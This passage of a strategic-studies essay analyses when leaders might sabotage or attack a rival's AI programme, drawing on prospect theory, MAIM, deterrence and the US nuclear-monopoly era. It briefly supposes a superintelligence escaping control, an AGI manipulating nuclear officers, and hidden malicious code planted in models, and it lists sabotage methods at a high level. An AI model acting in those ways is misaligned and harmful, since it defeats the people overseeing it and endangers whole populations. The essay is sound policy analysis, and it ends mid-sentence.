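| Politicians, disease (Weinberg) | 12 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Politicians, party's standing in the polls (Weinberg) | 47 per cent | 55 per cent |
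| Politicians, economy (Weinberg) | 33 per cent | 38 per cent |

Politicians therefore show the same loss-framing effect as ordinary people, at least when the question is about lives and only the wording changes. The evidence that disappointed expectations make them take risks is much weaker. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant, and Weinberg notes that Linde and Vis also found the effect in the disease problem but not in questions about votes. But his samples were small, and the result for the polls is compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 26. Some politicians also found the polls question hard to interpret, and he ran the study during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made the disease problem unusually vivid.

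Linde and Vis found that votes mattered more than policy in setting their subjects' reference points. If the same is true of heads of government, analysts who ask whether a country is winning or losing in AI may be looking at the wrong measure, because a prime minister who is far ahead in the polls may feel comfortable even while the country falls behind.

Vis and Stolwijk, in *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, also report that Dutch members of parliament gave less extra weight to very small probabilities than students did. In the earlier example, extra weight on a small chance of nuclear war made the declining state more cautious, so a leader who weights probabilities closer to their actual values is more willing to attack.

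Sheffer and colleagues also tested whether politicians persist with failing policies. They described a government loan scheme that had cost $500 million and returned less than promised, and asked whether to spend another $100 million on it. Of 382 politicians, 84 per cent voted to continue, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. The researchers interpret this as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep spending because of past losses. But officials in the scenario predicted that the extra money would recover the whole shortfall and pay for itself, so voting to continue could be sensible. If past losses were driving the choice, a larger loss should also have increased support, but 86 per cent of politicians voted to continue when the scheme was $50 million short and 81 per cent when it was $200 million short. The experiment shows that politicians are inclined to continue programmes, but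 it is weak evidence that past losses are the reason.

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) is the broadest comparison of elites and the public. It covers 162 comparisons in which researchers ran the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, officials and military officers. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 12 per cent of the comparisons. This is often taken to mean that researchers can study the public and apply the results to leaders.

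Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the calculation but weakened that inference. They removed 23 comparisons that were placebos or otherwise unsuitable, and found that only 28 of the remaining 139 experiments had a significant effect on the public. If an experiment does not affect either group, the two will look alike whatever their real differences. Where the public did respond, elites responded significantly differently 43 per cent of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting experiments with strong effects on one group also selects some chance results that the other group would not share. The similarity looks more solid for loss framing. When Guntermann and Lenz excluded well-known psychological biases, the share of comparisons that differed rose from 23 to 30 per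 cent, as we would expect if elites and the public share those biases.

None of this ranks individual leaders. Each participant saw only one version of the disease problem, so the researchers learned how wording affects a group's choices but not which members are more willing to take risks. Almost none of the participants will ever decide whether to start a war. Vis and Stolwijk point out that politicians have chosen to enter politics and been selected by their parties and voters, and that those who reach the very top have been through more selection.

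### Gambling with the state to save oneself

Powell's ruling faction, which rejected every peace deal for fear of losing office, had no preference for risk. George Downs and David Rocke modelled a similar problem for a leader already at war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). If voters will remove an executive whose war is going badly, he loses little by prolonging it, because he would be removed whether he stopped now or was defeated later, while an unlikely victory might save his job. The threat of removal, meant to deter leaders from starting bad wars, can therefore encourage them to continue one.

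Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), added that losing office is much less frightening than losing one's freedom or life. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 10, quiet retirement at 5, and prison or death at 0. The country is losing a war and can accept a modest defeat now or fight on, with a 20 per cent chance of victory and an 80 per cent chance of a crushing defeat, after which any leader would face prison or death. Fighting on is therefore worth 2. In a democracy, a modest defeat means retirement, which is worth 5, so the leader makes peace. A dictator with a strong police force can survive a modest defeat in office, which is worth 10, and also makes peace. In a regime that represses some of its opponents but cannot repress them all, however, even a modest defeat may put the leader in prison, in which case peace is worth 0 and the leader fights on.

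All three leaders are risk-neutral, and the odds of victory are the same for each. Goemans uses this argument to explain why Germany's leaders raised their war aims during the First World War as their prospects got worse. They feared that anything less than a large victory would bring revolution. In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), he and Giacomo Chiozza extended the argument to the start of conflicts and found that leaders in danger of violent overthrow were more likely to begin them.

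A leader may gamble because defeat would endanger him or because he likes risk, and it is hard to tell which from a single decision. The remedies differ. A promise of safe exile might persuade a frightened leader to stop, but it would not sway one who enjoys the gamble. Replacing the leader would remove a personal taste for risk, but the successor would inherit the incentive if defeat were just as dangerous for him. In an AI race, a leader would have this incentive if falling behind itself threatened his position. A government that has staked its reputation on winning gives its leader a private reason to gamble, separate from AI's effect on the balance of power.

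### Who can restrain a leader

Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested whether groups correct individual biases in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), using large experiments on foreign-policy choices. Groups were just as likely as individuals to gamble when facing losses. Whether one person was in charge or members decided as equals made no significant difference. The participants were not cabinet ministers, but the result suggests that discussion with advisers is not enough to correct a leader's bias.

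Advisers can also help by supplying information the leader lacks, but Elizabeth Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that this depends on the leader's own experience. Many of the same people advised George H. W. Bush about Iraq in 1991 and George W. Bush in 2003. The father knew enough about foreign policy to check their work, and they knew that he would. The son was less able to check it, so confident advisers were freer to ignore risks in their planning. On this account, replacing an experienced president with an inexperienced one can make a government more reckless even if both are equally cautious.

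Legislatures are best at restraining slow and visible decisions, such as an invasion, which they can debate while troops gather. They can hardly debate a secret cyberattack on a rival's AI laboratory. American law requires the president to inform congressional committees about covert action but does not let them veto it. The leader's own attitude to risk therefore matters more for sabotage than for war, and sabotage is the more likely of the two in an AI race.

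One-man rule removes most of the remaining restraints. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks divided authoritarian governments according to whether civilian or military elites could punish the leader. Civilian regimes with a strong ruling party started conflicts at about the same rate as democracies, while personal dictatorships and military regimes started more. A personal ruler has less to fear from failure, and his subordinates have good reasons to hide bad news. With so few restraints, the decision to go to war depends on the ruler's own attitude to risk, and nobody can push a cautious ruler into a war he doesn't want.

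### Xi Jinping and Donald Trump

Xi has moved China from the type of regime that Weeks finds relatively peaceful towards the type she finds dangerous. He abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has since removed many of the country's senior generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general and one of the few with combat experience. The purge could leave Xi with nobody willing to tell him a war would go badly, or it could mean he doesn't trust his armed forces enough to use them. M. Taylor Fravel, a specialist on Chinese strategy, warned in *Is China's Military Ready for War?* (2025) against taking much comfort from the second possibility, because China has gone to war before with forces that were not ready.

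Assessments of Xi differ. American intelligence agencies, in their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, judged China more cautious than Russia, Iran or North Korea about damaging its economic and diplomatic image through aggression. Jude Blanchette's *Xi's Gamble* (2021) describes a leader in a hurry, who thinks he has perhaps ten to fifteen years to exploit changes in technology and world politics. Both could be right, since the agencies were describing how China behaves and Blanchette was describing how much time Xi believes he has. Xi could be careful even though he is convinced that his opportunity is closing.

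Observers disagree even more about Trump. In May 2025 the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong coined the phrase "Trump Always Chickens Out" for the president's habit of announcing tariffs and retreating when markets fell. Trump replied that he was negotiating. In 2019 he had also called off a strike on Iran shortly before it was due to begin. But in June 2025 he ordered the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, and in January 2026 he sent American forces to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

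In most of this record, Trump seems to accept sharp risks when he expects a short operation and a weak response, and to retreat when the losses are visible and keep growing. If so, his taste for risk would be fairly ordinary, but he would be unusually confident about certain odds. His actions against Iran and Venezuela would then be poor guides to what he would do against China, which can answer with nuclear weapons. His years in property and casinos are no better as evidence, since O'Neill cites research on executives and others showing that people's attitudes to risk are fairly consistent within one type of danger, such as money or physical harm, but quite different across types.

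Leaders' words are an even worse source, because a leader can gain from seeming reckless. In October 2024 Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that he would not need to use force to prevent a blockade of Taiwan, since Xi respected him and knew he was crazy. Either a calm or a rash leader might say this to frighten a rival. Scholars who do "operational code" analysis try to avoid relying on the content of such remarks by coding the verbs in a leader's speeches. Their index of risk depends on how evenly a leader's statements are spread across different kinds of action, such as promises, threats and punishments. They treat a more even spread as a sign of caution, on the theory that a careful leader hedges. But speechwriters choose many of those verbs, and using an even mixture of threats and promises is quite different from preferring a sure outcome to a gamble.

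## What changes for a state falling behind in AI

Whether a leader would attack a rival's AI programme depends on how attacking compares with waiting, as well as on the leader's attitude to risk. A leader needs a taste for risk only when attacking is the worse bet, and several features of an AI race change how good each bet is.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), presents a four-variable framework for judging these bets. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the variables as the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different kinds of preventive action would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. That conflict could be a war, or a stronger rival might simply make excessive demands.

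Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to war, and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They think the danger is greatest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, concludes that the future of conflict over AI probably depends mainly on whether leaders believe in AGI. Belief is certainly necessary, because a leader who sees AI as ordinary software has nothing to prevent. But two of the four variables concern whether force works and what the attacker would lose by using it, so a leader who fully believes in AGI might still find no attack worth ordering.

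### How fast the rival pulls away

In the earlier bargaining example, a sudden fall in the declining state's chance of victory could justify a war with far greater losses than a gradual fall could. A faster decline gives the state more to lose by waiting, even though its odds of winning today are the same, so it can give even a leader who dislikes risk a reason to act.

The measured gap between the United States and China is fairly short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so it may miss a larger lead inside a company's laboratory.

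However, the military significance of a gap in months depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a frontrunner with a seven-month lead can automate tasks twice as long as the laggard can. If an intelligence explosion shortened the doubling time to one month and the laggard stayed seven months behind, the frontrunner could automate tasks 128 times as long.

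In his essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives a reason to expect the military shift to be slower than that. Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, make thousands of small decisions and train the armed forces to use it. A lagging state's leader who accepted this would expect to have years to copy the weapon, counter it or negotiate. The argument is weaker if AI can also run the factories, but even automated factories take time to build.

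A very fast shift could be over before the lagging state reacts. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a sudden jump in American capabilities might surprise China, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. The most dangerous speed is therefore one that frightens the lagging state but leaves it time to prepare an attack.

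### How long the lead lasts

A laggard that expects to catch up soon has little reason to fight. Suppose it now receives half of a stake that yields 1 a year, and each future year is discounted by a tenth, as before. From next year, it would receive nothing while the rival led. The laggard would lose 0.45 from a one-year lead, about 1.2 from a three-year lead, and 4.5 from a permanent one. If an attack were certain to prevent the lead, a risk-neutral leader would accept war losses up to ten times as large to stop a permanent lead as to stop a one-year lead.

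The laggard could be a fast follower, letting its rival make the expensive discoveries and then copying them. Delaney thinks China may prefer this to sabotage if progress is fairly slow, or if it can keep stealing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. But China would still need chips to run the stolen weights, and it has fewer than the United States. The frontrunner could also use a brief lead to sabotage the laggard's programme and make the lead permanent. Tight security around American models would protect the lead, but it would also remove one of the laggard's alternatives to force.

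The stakes also depend on what the frontrunner would do with a lasting lead. Delaney points out that a decisive strategic advantage would let the United States get its way, but a confrontation could divert resources from a booming economy, and a few surviving Chinese missiles could still destroy American cities. The United States might therefore leave China alone. A Chinese leader who expected this would find waiting more attractive, though an American promise to do so would add little reassurance because of the commitment problem.

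An American lead could also harm China if the United States lost control of a superintelligence, which might then disempower both countries. A Chinese leader who took this danger seriously would have a reason to slow the American programme even if they fully trusted the American president, and would also have a reason to slow China's.

### What the laggard can see

AI is much harder to count than missiles and aircraft, as Rendall and colleagues point out, which is one reason two governments may disagree about who is ahead. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its forces, so both might go to war expecting to win. Poor information can thus distort a leader's estimate of the odds of winning as well as the stakes.

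Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer because states would form consistent expectations. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed of the race is dangerous. He warns that rivals will cut corners on safety and that a state that thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first.

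Kreps makes a good case for transparency where the danger is a mistake, since it could stop a government from attacking a programme that was making no progress. But the commitment problem can cause war even between leaders who know everything about each other, so clear proof of a fast and permanent shift would make an attack more likely.

Doubt about AGI's effects might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper Karl Mueller published in July 2025. The same doubt might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

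Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether the leader can wait and see. Suppose a rival's AGI is equally likely to leave the laggard with 70 or 10 on the 0-to-100 scale, while sabotage now would leave it with 36 for certain. Waiting is worth 40 on average, so a risk-neutral leader waits. For a risk-averse leader with square-root utility, waiting is only as good as a certain 33, so this leader orders the sabotage. If waiting were certain to leave the state with 40, both leaders would wait.

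Suppose the leader can learn which outcome is coming while there is still time for sabotage. Waiting then leads to 70 or 36, an average of 53, so both leaders wait. Uncertainty restrains leaders who expect to learn more while they can still act. But it can push a cautious leader towards force if the chance to act will disappear before they learn more.

Even a well-informed state that is falling behind must decide when to act, and AI progress has no obvious threshold for action. Delaney contrasts this with a nuclear strike, which either happens or doesn't. AI's ability to speed up its own development is also a matter of degree, so its onset provides no clear threshold either. The United States could also enlarge its data centres and training runs in steps each too small to provoke an attack.

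Suppose there are ten such steps, the laggard loses 3 points at each, and it would lose 12 by launching an attack that prevented all the remaining steps. A leader who foresaw all ten would attack at once to avoid losing 30. A leader who thought each step might be the last would keep waiting, and after six steps an attack would no longer reduce the state's losses. The lack of a threshold doesn't change the total stakes, but it makes them harder to recognise in time, which favours inaction among leaders of every temperament.

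Delaney gives two reasons deterrence might still work despite this. A vague threat can deter, as it does when Russia limits its flights into NATO airspace without knowing which one NATO would shoot down. The laggard could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show the frontrunner where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. But the frontrunner might mistake the first attacks for ordinary espionage or assume the laggard was bluffing. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

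### Sabotage without a war

Delaney lists ways to attack an AI programme in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
- covert physical damage, for instance by hiring criminals to cut cables;
- the repeated assassination of leading researchers;
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies;
- nuclear strikes, including explosions at high altitude that would destroy electronics over a wide area.

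He thinks China is much less likely to use the methods near the end of the list. The mildest methods matter most because they offer some of the benefits of preventive war without its worst risks.

Suppose again that accepting decline is worth 40 to the laggard. A cyberattack has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, which would raise the laggard's result to 55. There is a 10 per cent chance that it fails and the rival traces it and retaliates, which would leave the laggard with 10. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases, it fails without consequences and the result stays at 40. The cyberattack is worth 44.5 on average. Even the risk-averse leader, who refused to fight the war in the first example, finds it as good as a sure 43 and so prefers it to accepting decline.

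Leaders therefore need much less risk acceptance to order cheap, deniable sabotage, but temperament still affects how much danger of exposure they will tolerate. If the chance of success is 50 per cent, the risk-averse leader would order the cyberattack only if the chance of retaliation were below about 17 per cent. The limit is 25 per cent for the risk-neutral leader and about 47 per cent for the risk-acceptant leader with squared utility.

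A campaign of attacks is riskier than a single attack. If a rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of tracing each attack, it has a 41 per cent chance of tracing at least one of five. Even a cautious leader who begins such a campaign might therefore end up in a dangerous confrontation.

Rendall and colleagues also note that it is unclear how well cyberattacks would work. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

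A short delay could be more valuable in an AI race. The average gap is seven months, so a state that delayed the leader by six could nearly catch up, provided that its own programme escaped retaliation. Delaney adds that China might insert hidden malicious code into American models, or just claim that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to trust those models with military tasks, even though no data centre had been damaged.

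Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues sorts the ways of averting such attacks into denial, punishment and inducement. A state can protect or conceal its AI facilities so that attacks look likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer transparency and shared technology so that its rival prefers peace. Of the three, deniability weakens punishment most, because a government has to know who attacked it before it can retaliate. Inducements don't depend on identifying the attacker, but they face the commitment problem.

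### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The strongest case for expecting sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predict that great powers will disable a rival's projects, by cyberattack or if necessary by physical force, rather than let it gain a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Delaney explains, they think it is already the default and want governments to make it more stable.

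Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). A government may race to build superintelligence because it thinks this would give it a decisive strategic advantage, but if it is right, its rival has just as strong a reason to prevent it from winning. This is a good objection to expecting a decisive American lead and a passive China. It is weaker as a forecast, because Chinese leaders may not share the American belief about superintelligence, or may come to share it too late to respond.

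Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China, if it did expect this, would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect.

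Delaney's estimates also imply a 42 per cent chance of effective Chinese attacks, and a 17 per cent chance that such attacks occur and the United States refuses to back down. The second outcome need not lead to war, since the attacks might all be covert and the United States might rebuild in safer places. The estimates are therefore compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war. But they are one analyst's judgement, and they suggest that MAIM is nearly as likely to lead to a confrontation as it is to work.

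*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND response to the proposal, describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The two differ in when a government has to attack. In a nuclear standoff, it can keep the peace by doing nothing, because it needs to use its weapons only after an attack, whereas under MAIM it has to attack whenever a rival gets too far ahead. For this reason, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's project on the geopolitics of AGI, calls MAIM "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction".

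Supporters and critics of MAIM also want opposite things from data centres. Delaney reasons that anyone who prefers MAIM to an unchecked American race should want data centres far from towns and military bases, so that sabotage kills fewer people. By the same reasoning, they should oppose the very highest levels of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

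Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) instead proposes making American AI resilient enough that attacking it achieves little. Burdette and Demelash similarly suggest dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. In the cyberattack example, if the chance of retaliation stays at 10 per cent, the risk-neutral leader abandons sabotage once its chance of success falls below 20 per cent.

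Making data centres resilient to sabotage seems the better policy if the frontrunner does it before the laggard is afraid. If the frontrunner does it late, the laggard has a reason to attack at once, because it can see that it is losing its last chance for easy sabotage. A laggard that is already desperate might also turn from cyberattacks to missiles. Supporters of MAIM are right to worry about this escalation, but deliberately leaving data centres exposed would also invite attacks from leaders who would otherwise have accepted second place.

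### What nuclear weapons do to the bet

An open attack on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. Delaney expects fear of escalation to restrain China, especially if the United States has promised fierce retaliation. Because nuclear weapons make an attack more dangerous for the attacker, a leader who orders one must be either more willing to take risks or much more pessimistic about the consequences of not attacking.

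Fearon argues that nuclear weapons also make waiting a better choice. His example is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with South Korea's or America's, but whose nuclear forces still protect it well against invasion. It has kept those weapons despite vast American superiority. China would have far more to bargain with than North Korea, even if American AI made the American economy many times larger than China's.

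This protection would fail if AGI could disable the laggard's nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a state could defend itself by cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks and choosing among its plans by a private coin toss, which no AI could predict. If missile defences became excellent, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. The attacker would also need an enormously complicated plan to work the first time, without having tested it in real conditions.

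Simple arithmetic supports him. If a laggard has 50 hidden warheads and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 8 per cent. At 99 per cent per warhead, it is still only 61 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the warheads fail independently, and an AI that took over the command system could disable all of them together. The laggard's chance of keeping any usable warheads therefore depends heavily on whether it can really isolate that system.

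Fearon admits that he has no good answer to an AGI that could manipulate the officers in charge or a country's leaders. He adds that we can't discuss policy sensibly if we let AGI have whatever powers we can imagine. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set the problem aside. They compare people who ask whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their comparison is a reason to be less certain, but a leader can't use it to estimate how likely the danger is.

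Whether the laggard attacks can depend on how likely it thinks it is to lose its deterrent. Suppose waiting is worth 40 to the laggard if its deterrent survives and 0 if the deterrent fails. An open attack has a 10 per cent chance of victory, worth 100, and otherwise leads to disaster, worth 0. The table shows how likely the loss of the deterrent must seem before each leader attacks.

| Leader | Attacks if the chance of losing the deterrent is above |
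|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 84 per cent |
| Risk-neutral | 75 per cent |
| Risk-acceptant | 38 per cent |

If leaders accept Fearon's argument that the chance is 10 per cent, none of those in the table attacks, and at 50 per cent only the risk-acceptant leader does. Nuclear weapons therefore make a leader's temperament matter again for open war, although it matters much less for covert sabotage.

A state that is falling behind and fears for its nuclear deterrent has options besides attacking or surrendering. According to a LawAI commentary, such states are likely to adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

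Such a step can look prudent. Suppose the lagging state has a 20 per cent chance of losing its deterrent if it does nothing. An automated system would remove that danger but carry a 2 per cent chance of causing an accidental nuclear war, which is also worth 0. Every leader in the table would install it, because it cuts the chance of disaster from 20 to 2 per cent. The other side would then face a risk it did not choose. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could themselves be dangerous. Such efforts seem a more likely route to nuclear war than a planned attack on data centres.

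A state that is falling behind might also start a crisis, since Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk a nuclear war that it would not choose to fight. A leader who does this accepts some chance of disaster in the hope that the rival will give way first. Khrushchev and Kennedy both took that risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Taiwan is the most obvious place for a war between the United States and China, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two countries already disagree about its status. Delaney writes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun there. A leader who would never start a war over AI might then attack the rival's AI during a war that began for another reason.

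### Attacks by the state that has already won

Burdette and Demelash think states are more likely to wage preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

Their four variables suggest why. A laggard that attacks before AGI exists has to act on a forecast, against a rival that is still roughly its equal. A state that already has AGI knows much better what it would lose by sharing it, and may have better tools for disabling its rival's programme. Its preventive strike would be more likely to succeed than the laggard's and less likely to bring ruin, so its leader would not need to be as willing to take risks. The rival's nuclear weapons would still be a strong reason for restraint, which helps explain why Burdette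 and Demelash consider even this kind of war unlikely.

Waiting becomes less attractive if the laggard's leader expects the frontrunner to strike to defend its monopoly. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the new monopolist attacks and leaves the laggard with 10, and otherwise the laggard keeps 40. Waiting is then worth 31 on average. Going to war first, with a 35 per cent chance of victory, is still worth 35, so the risk-neutral leader who previously accepted decline would now fight.

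## Whether the state in front consolidates its lead or restrains itself

A frontrunner also faces decline when a rival is catching up. Burdette and Demelash judge that states are more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, and this applies to the frontrunner's leader. That leader can consolidate the lead by withholding chips from the rival, sabotaging its programme or attacking it. The leader can also show restraint by leaving the rival alone and accepting that the lead may shrink.

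### Why press the advantage, and why hold back

People who favour consolidation usually argue that the opportunity will pass and that acting does the frontrunner little harm while the rival is weak. Suppose the frontrunner's position is worth 80 on the 0-to-100 scale and will fall to 60 once the rival catches up. A successful strike preserves the 80, and a failed one starts a war that leaves 20. A risk-neutral leader strikes if the chance of success is above 67 per cent. If that chance is 75 per cent now but will drop to 60 when the rival disperses its data centres, the leader has to strike before then or not at all. If the rival is so weak that even a failed strike leaves 50, any chance of success above 33 per cent is enough.

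Most American advocates of consolidation want to build faster rather than attack rivals. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president, calls for programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project and for inexpensive steps now that would ensure American domination. *The Free World Must Prevail* (Situational Awareness, 2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that only American leadership offers a realistic path to a nonproliferation regime for superintelligence. Such a regime would also make a temporary American lead last.

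One reason for restraint is that the rival may never catch up. If there is only an even chance that it will, waiting is worth 70, and a strike is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds 83 per cent. Consolidation can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that other states can treat a bid for dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. If pressing ahead is worth 80 without an attack and 20 with one, the frontrunner does better to settle for 60 once the chance of attack exceeds one in three.

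The state in front may also have less to lose from a shrinking lead than advocates of consolidation assume. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (January 2026) that a gap matters only if it is large enough to threaten the security of the American homeland. They think nuclear deterrence makes that unlikely and conclude that China's pursuit of AI is not an existential threat.

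Finally, voters, legislators or a leader's own conscience may rule out an unprovoked attack. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that democracies don't wage preventive wars against rising rivals. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the US Defense Department, suggests that people forget the counter-evidence because they don't want to associate democracies with plans for starting wars. Its examples include British talk of destroying rival fleets in harbour and French and Polish thoughts of a preventive war against Hitler. None of these attacks took place, so the examples show that such limits don't stop officials from planning an attack, but the limits may still stop them from launching one.

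### When the lead feels like property

People are usually cautious about gains, which seems to favour restraint, but a leader who already regards the lead as his own will feel the rival's progress as a loss. The table applies the 1992 median estimates to the first example above, in which a risk-neutral leader needs a 67 per cent chance of success.

| How the leader regards the lead | Rival catching up | Successful strike | Failed strike | Strikes if the chance of success is above |
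|---|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary piece of luck | no change | a gain of 20 | a loss of 40 | 90 per cent |
| The state's rightful position | a loss of 20 | no change | a loss of 60 | 62 per cent |

Leaders who see their state's technological lead as luck almost never strike. Those who see it as a possession strike much more readily, but only slightly more readily than risk-neutral leaders.

The effect reverses if failure would be catastrophic. Suppose a failed strike means nuclear war, which the leader scores at 400 below the present position. A risk-neutral leader strikes if the chance of nuclear war is below 5 per cent. The possessive leader gives that small chance extra weight and strikes only if it is below about 2.5 per cent, although the formula is least reliable for chances this small. So fear of losing a lead should make leaders somewhat bolder against weak rivals and more careful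 with dangerous ones. Leaders who weighed expected gains and losses in the ordinary way would also attack weak rivals more often than dangerous ones, so finding that pattern in history would not specifically support prospect theory.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet programme. In 1946 it proposed to put atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working, and Moscow refused. In the same year Congress barred the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The United States therefore offered to give up its monopoly but worked hard to keep it until then.

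The fact that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs is only limited evidence of restraint, because an attack would have been difficult and risky. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and around fifty in 1948, and it had sent most of its army home. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

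American leaders also didn't know how long they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A leader who waits for the last good moment to strike can easily miss it, and so could a frontrunner in AI.

Talk of preventive war grew after the American nuclear monopoly ended. The historian Marc Trachtenberg traced it in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), an article on American strategy from 1949 to 1954. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, he thinks the Cold War impulse toward preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realised, though two of his reviewers found him a little too enthusiastic about the idea.

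American officials did discuss preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1950 the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the commandant of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week if ordered to. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war that September, but in January 1952 he wrote a private note about giving Moscow a ten-day ultimatum, with all-out war to follow if it refused. He never sent the ultimatum. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this violated the country's founding principles. By the end of that year, President Eisenhower's official security policy ruled out preventive war.

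Officials worried most when the American advantage was about to disappear, which fits both the argument about a closing window and the idea that a lead feels like property once someone threatens it. Neither explains why the United States held back. Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread but met strong American resistance to attacking first. NSC-68, the government's main strategy review of 1950, gave both moral and practical reasons for restraint. It called a surprise attack repugnant to many Americans and estimated that an atomic attack would not make the Kremlin surrender. The two kinds of reason are hard to separate because no president had to decide whether to launch a preventive war that his advisers thought would be wrong but easy.

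The United States had another way to recover its advantage. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 and then greatly expanded the armed forces. A leader who hates losing a lead will often prefer to build a new one if that seems possible. A frontrunner in AI can usually hope that its next model will restore its lead.

### China's bomb

The argument that a state loses little by attacking a weak rival should have been much stronger in the early 1960s, when China was poor and had no nuclear weapons. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the American debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was worried enough about a Chinese bomb to have his envoy, Averell Harriman, ask in July 1963 whether Khrushchev would help stop China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also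 considered air strikes, a blockade and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

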